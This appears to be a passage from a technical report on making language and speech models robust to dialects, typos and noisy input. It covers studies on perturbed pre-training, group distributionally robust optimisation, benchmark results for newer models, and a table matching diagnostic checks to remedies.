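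Further pre-training can help with dialects even when no dialect text is deliberately included. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (August 2026), Srivastava and Chiang trained Llama-2-7B further on standard German, Italian and Arabic text, either unaltered or altered in one of four ways. They then froze the model, trained simple classifiers on its internal values using only standard text, and tested the classifiers on dialects. Results improved in 43 of 45 comparisons with the original model. The average gain was 3.0 points on dialects and 0.8 on standard text, although scores on one German task fell by about 2 points in standard German.

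Randomly misspelling at most one character per word was one of the crudest alterations and the most effective. It gave the best dialect results in six of nine settings. Its average gain across all nine was 4.3 points, compared with 2.8 for unaltered text, so about two thirds of the benefit came from more text in the language. The misspellings added most in German, where the tested dialects differ from the standard largely in spelling. They added nothing on average in Arabic, where dialect words split into about as many tokens as standard ones.

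Srivastava and Chiang found signs that the two kinds of training work differently. With misspelled text, the dialects that gained most were those whose sentences had moved closest to their standard versions in the model's internal values (a correlation of 0.81). With unaltered text, gains correlated instead with better prediction of the text (0.38). These correlations support the explanation but don't prove it. The tests used classifiers, and a model's written answers might not improve as much.

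Mizumoto and colleagues tested whether training models to translate some spoken Japanese dialects into English helps them translate others. They added about 2,500 dialect recordings to some 3 million standard Japanese ones, then tested the models on a separate set of dialects and sentences. Translation of most of the unseen dialects improved relative to standard Japanese. Training the speech encoder, which turns sound into the values that the language model receives, helped further, especially with Tsugaru and other dialects that the models had translated badly. The models with a trained encoder also trained for twice as many steps, which may explain part of the gain.

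The reported measure is the ratio of the dialect score to the standard score, which can rise without any benefit to dialect speakers. One model scored 0.206 on dialect and 0.295 on standard speech, a ratio of 0.70. If its standard score fell by 0.02, the ratio would rise to 0.75 with no change in the dialect score. Standard scores shifted by up to about 0.02 in either direction, but they rose slightly on average, so falling standard scores are unlikely to explain the overall trend.

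### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where "loss" means the error measure that training tries to reduce. A small group counts for little in that average. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead:

ordinary training: minimise Σ (share of group *g* × loss of group *g*)

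group DRO: minimise the largest loss of any group

Suppose 90% of the training requests are in standard English, with a loss of 0.20, and 10% are in a dialect, with a loss of 0.80. The average loss is 0.26. A change to the model would lower the dialect loss to 0.50 but raise the standard English loss to 0.25. This would raise the average to 0.275 but reduce the largest group loss from 0.80 to 0.50. Group DRO would therefore make the change, since it minimizes the largest group loss, while ordinary training would not, since it minimizes the average.

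In practice, the program gives each group a weight and updates it at every step:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × loss of the group)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and trains on the weighted loss, so groups with high losses count more and more in training. The constant η sets how fast the weights change.

Group DRO needs a group label for each training example, and it protects only the labeled groups. A large network can also fit its training data so closely that every group's loss is near zero, which leaves almost no difference between groups for the method to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to combine it with strong limits on how closely the network could fit the data. On the WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues found that large gaps between performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions remained even with group DRO and similar methods.

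### Whether better models make remedies unnecessary

Some evidence suggests that developers could reduce the loss just by waiting for better models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, including distorting the syntax and encoding the text visually. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. The Qwen model also reasons step by step, so reasoning alone can't explain why the stronger models lost less.

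A strong model did much worse on ordinary typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard typos to short questions. GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, the most of any leading configuration tested, although it was about as accurate as the standard mode on clean text. The contrast may arise because a capable model can work out the rule behind a systematic distortion and reverse it, while random typos follow no such rule. The ranking of the two modes is uncertain because each task had only 100 questions, but the loss is still large enough to matter.

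Reasoning can also make the loss worse. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that thinking models handled noise worse than non-thinking ones in most scenarios, because they often invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of models' written reasoning and found that it was lower when questions had been altered. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the alteration has not already degraded the reasoning itself.

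Larger models were not reliably better in Sami and colleagues' test of Bengali dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) notes that training data lean heavily towards standard American English, and making a model larger does not change that. A newer model is still worth trying first when switching takes little effort or money, as long as the developer repeats the whole test rather than assuming that a higher baseline score means a smaller drop.

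### Choosing and checking a remedy

Chen and colleagues argue that developers should measure each component before choosing a remedy, since the same drop can have different causes. In their email test, for example, reducing the loss from verbose requests required a better retriever. A developer can locate the loss by replacing each component's output in turn with the correct result and checking whether the final answer recovers.

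| What the check shows | Cheapest remedy to try |
|---|---|
| People can't answer from the altered input either | Ask the user |
| A correct transcript restores the answer | Turn off noise suppression, then try another recogniser |
| Supplying the right document restores the answer | Replace the retriever |
| A person's standard rewording restores the answer | Restate requests automatically |
| Answers vary with wording, but most are right | Vote over paraphrases |
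| None of these helps | Further training |

After applying a remedy, the developer should retest the model on variations that weren't used to build it. If the remedy was training on Indian and Nigerian English, the developer should test another variety of English as well as new speakers of those two. A model fitted with a denoiser for rain should also be tested on other kinds of image damage, because users will send pictures with those too.

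The retest also has to include the standard-form baseline, since most requests are usually in that form. Suppose an assistant gets 92% of 900 standard requests right and 72% of 100 dialect requests. A remedy that raises the dialect score to 82% but lowers the standard score to 90% gains 10 correct answers and loses 18. Applying it only to dialect requests would avoid that loss, but the system would have to recognise the dialect reliably, and the developer would have to test that step too.
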